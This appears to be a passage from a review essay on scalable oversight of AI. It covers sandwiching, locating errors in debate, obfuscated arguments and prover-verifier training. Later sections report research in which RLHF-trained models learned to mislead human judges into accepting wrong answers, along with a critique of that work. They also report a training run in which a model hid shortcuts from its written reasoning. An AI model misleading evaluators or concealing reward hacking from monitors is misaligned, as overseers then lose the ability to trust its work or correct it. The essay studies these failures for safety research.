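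Users in this study state their own preferences, on which they are the authority, and don't have to find errors in the finished work. Someone can know that they want visitors to log in by email without being able to tell whether the login code is secure. Zhou and colleagues leave supervision of the code itself to future work.

Sandwiching becomes harder as models improve, because it needs experts who are better judges than the model. When GPT-6 Astra solved calculations in theoretical physics, it exposed errors in the specialists' solutions. For tasks like these, there may no longer be anyone who can serve as the expert.

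### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Most of these experiments count the overseer as successful if the final verdict is right. Recchia and colleagues argue in *FindTheFlaws* that a right verdict is weak evidence of success, because an overseer who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason may fail on harder problems or better-written mistakes.

Correctly locating an error is stronger evidence that a judge is careful than correctly rejecting the solution. Suppose a careful judge finds the true error in 90% of flawed ten-step solutions, while a careless judge rejects half of all solutions at random and blames a random step. You think you are equally likely to be dealing with either one. If the judge rejects a flawed solution, the chance that this is the careful judge rises from 50% to 64%. If the judge also names the right step, which the careless judge would do for only 5% of flawed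 solutions, the chance rises to 95%.

In a debate, the side arguing for the right answer may win with a false objection. If judges often reward such wins, training teaches models to make persuasive objections, whether or not they are true. Counting correct verdicts wouldn't reveal this, but checking whether the winning side had found the real flaw would.

*FindTheFlaws* therefore supplies five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts have identified the errors. Experts did better than the best models tested on some of these tasks, so they could serve as the reference in a sandwiching experiment. The collections also allow a stricter test, in which non-experts have to find the real error with a model's help. None of the oversight experiments above tested people this way on chains of reasoning.

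### Knowing that an argument fails but not where

Sometimes nobody can point to the error. Barnes and colleagues described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument leads to a false conclusion even though each step looks plausible. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a reader thinks each one is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 37%, so the reader should doubt the conclusion even without a good objection to any step. If the reader then learns that exactly one step is wrong, but not which, marking any particular step as the error has a 1% chance of being right, so the reader can give outcome feedback but can't reliably locate the error.

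In the algebra example, substituting a number into each line showed where the error was. With a similar test for the 100-step argument, the reader could check the middle, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on, finding the error in at most seven tests. The reader has no such test for an obfuscated argument, because they can't tell whether a partial argument is still sound.

A related difficulty is that a model may be unable to explain what it has learned. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model arguing about which word most probably comes next in a technical document. It may get the right answer from thousands of small patterns that it can't put into words. If another word is easier to defend, debate could reward the model for choosing that one. The models in the OpenAI study of summaries, which detected flaws they didn't state, may have had a mild form of this problem.

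An overseer who could not do the work can accept an argument only if every step passes a check, and treat an argument too long or unclear to check as unproven. This rejects some correct work, but it gives developers a reason to train models whose work people can follow. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues tried this kind of training on grade-school mathematics. They trained one model to write correct solutions, another to write convincing false ones, and a weaker checker to tell them apart. The first model's solutions became easier to check, but they were slightly less accurate than those of a model trained only to be correct.

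Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave a mathematical reply in 2023. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. The result applies to questions that break down into steps a judge can check, but many real arguments don't break down so neatly. In the same year, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped people judge answers about a story they hadn't read. But a quotation from the story could settle many of the disputes, so there was less room for obfuscation than in a long technical argument.

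### Training against the flaws people can see

A model that receives a penalty whenever someone notices an error can improve its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that people don't notice. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported the second outcome. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a reward model that predicts people's judgements. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work barely became more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

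| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers had spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

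However, the training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the stories so short that an estimated 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, not for being true.

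Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the questions with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they withheld the text again but kept their other changes, including the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so missing information alone doesn't explain the original fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

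Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with little computing power often have to shorten texts, and that a reward model without the story resembles a person with no time to read it. This fairly describes some weak supervision, but it doesn't make the percentages a good guide to ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the model enough information to answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

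Google gives a more recent example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

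Marks on written reasoning could have the same effect, because they penalise what the marker can see there. Google cites this training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This approach gives up marks on the reasoning as a training signal but still allows marks on the finished work.

Marks on finished work might be more reliable than simple approval, since a marker has to examine individual steps. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether an output was right, and suggest that future research test more detailed feedback. Models they trained with a reward for true correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when the answers were wrong, so the accuracy of the feedback matters as well as the pressure to score well.

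Developers can also check whether training has removed errors or only hidden them by having experts examine a sample of work and keeping the results out of training. Suppose that before training, experts find errors in 30% of solutions and ordinary markers find them in 20%. After training, the markers find errors in 8%, a fall of 60%, but experts still find them in 24%, so the true fall is only 20%. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from errors that the markers no longer notice. This check works only as long as someone can find the errors that the markers miss.
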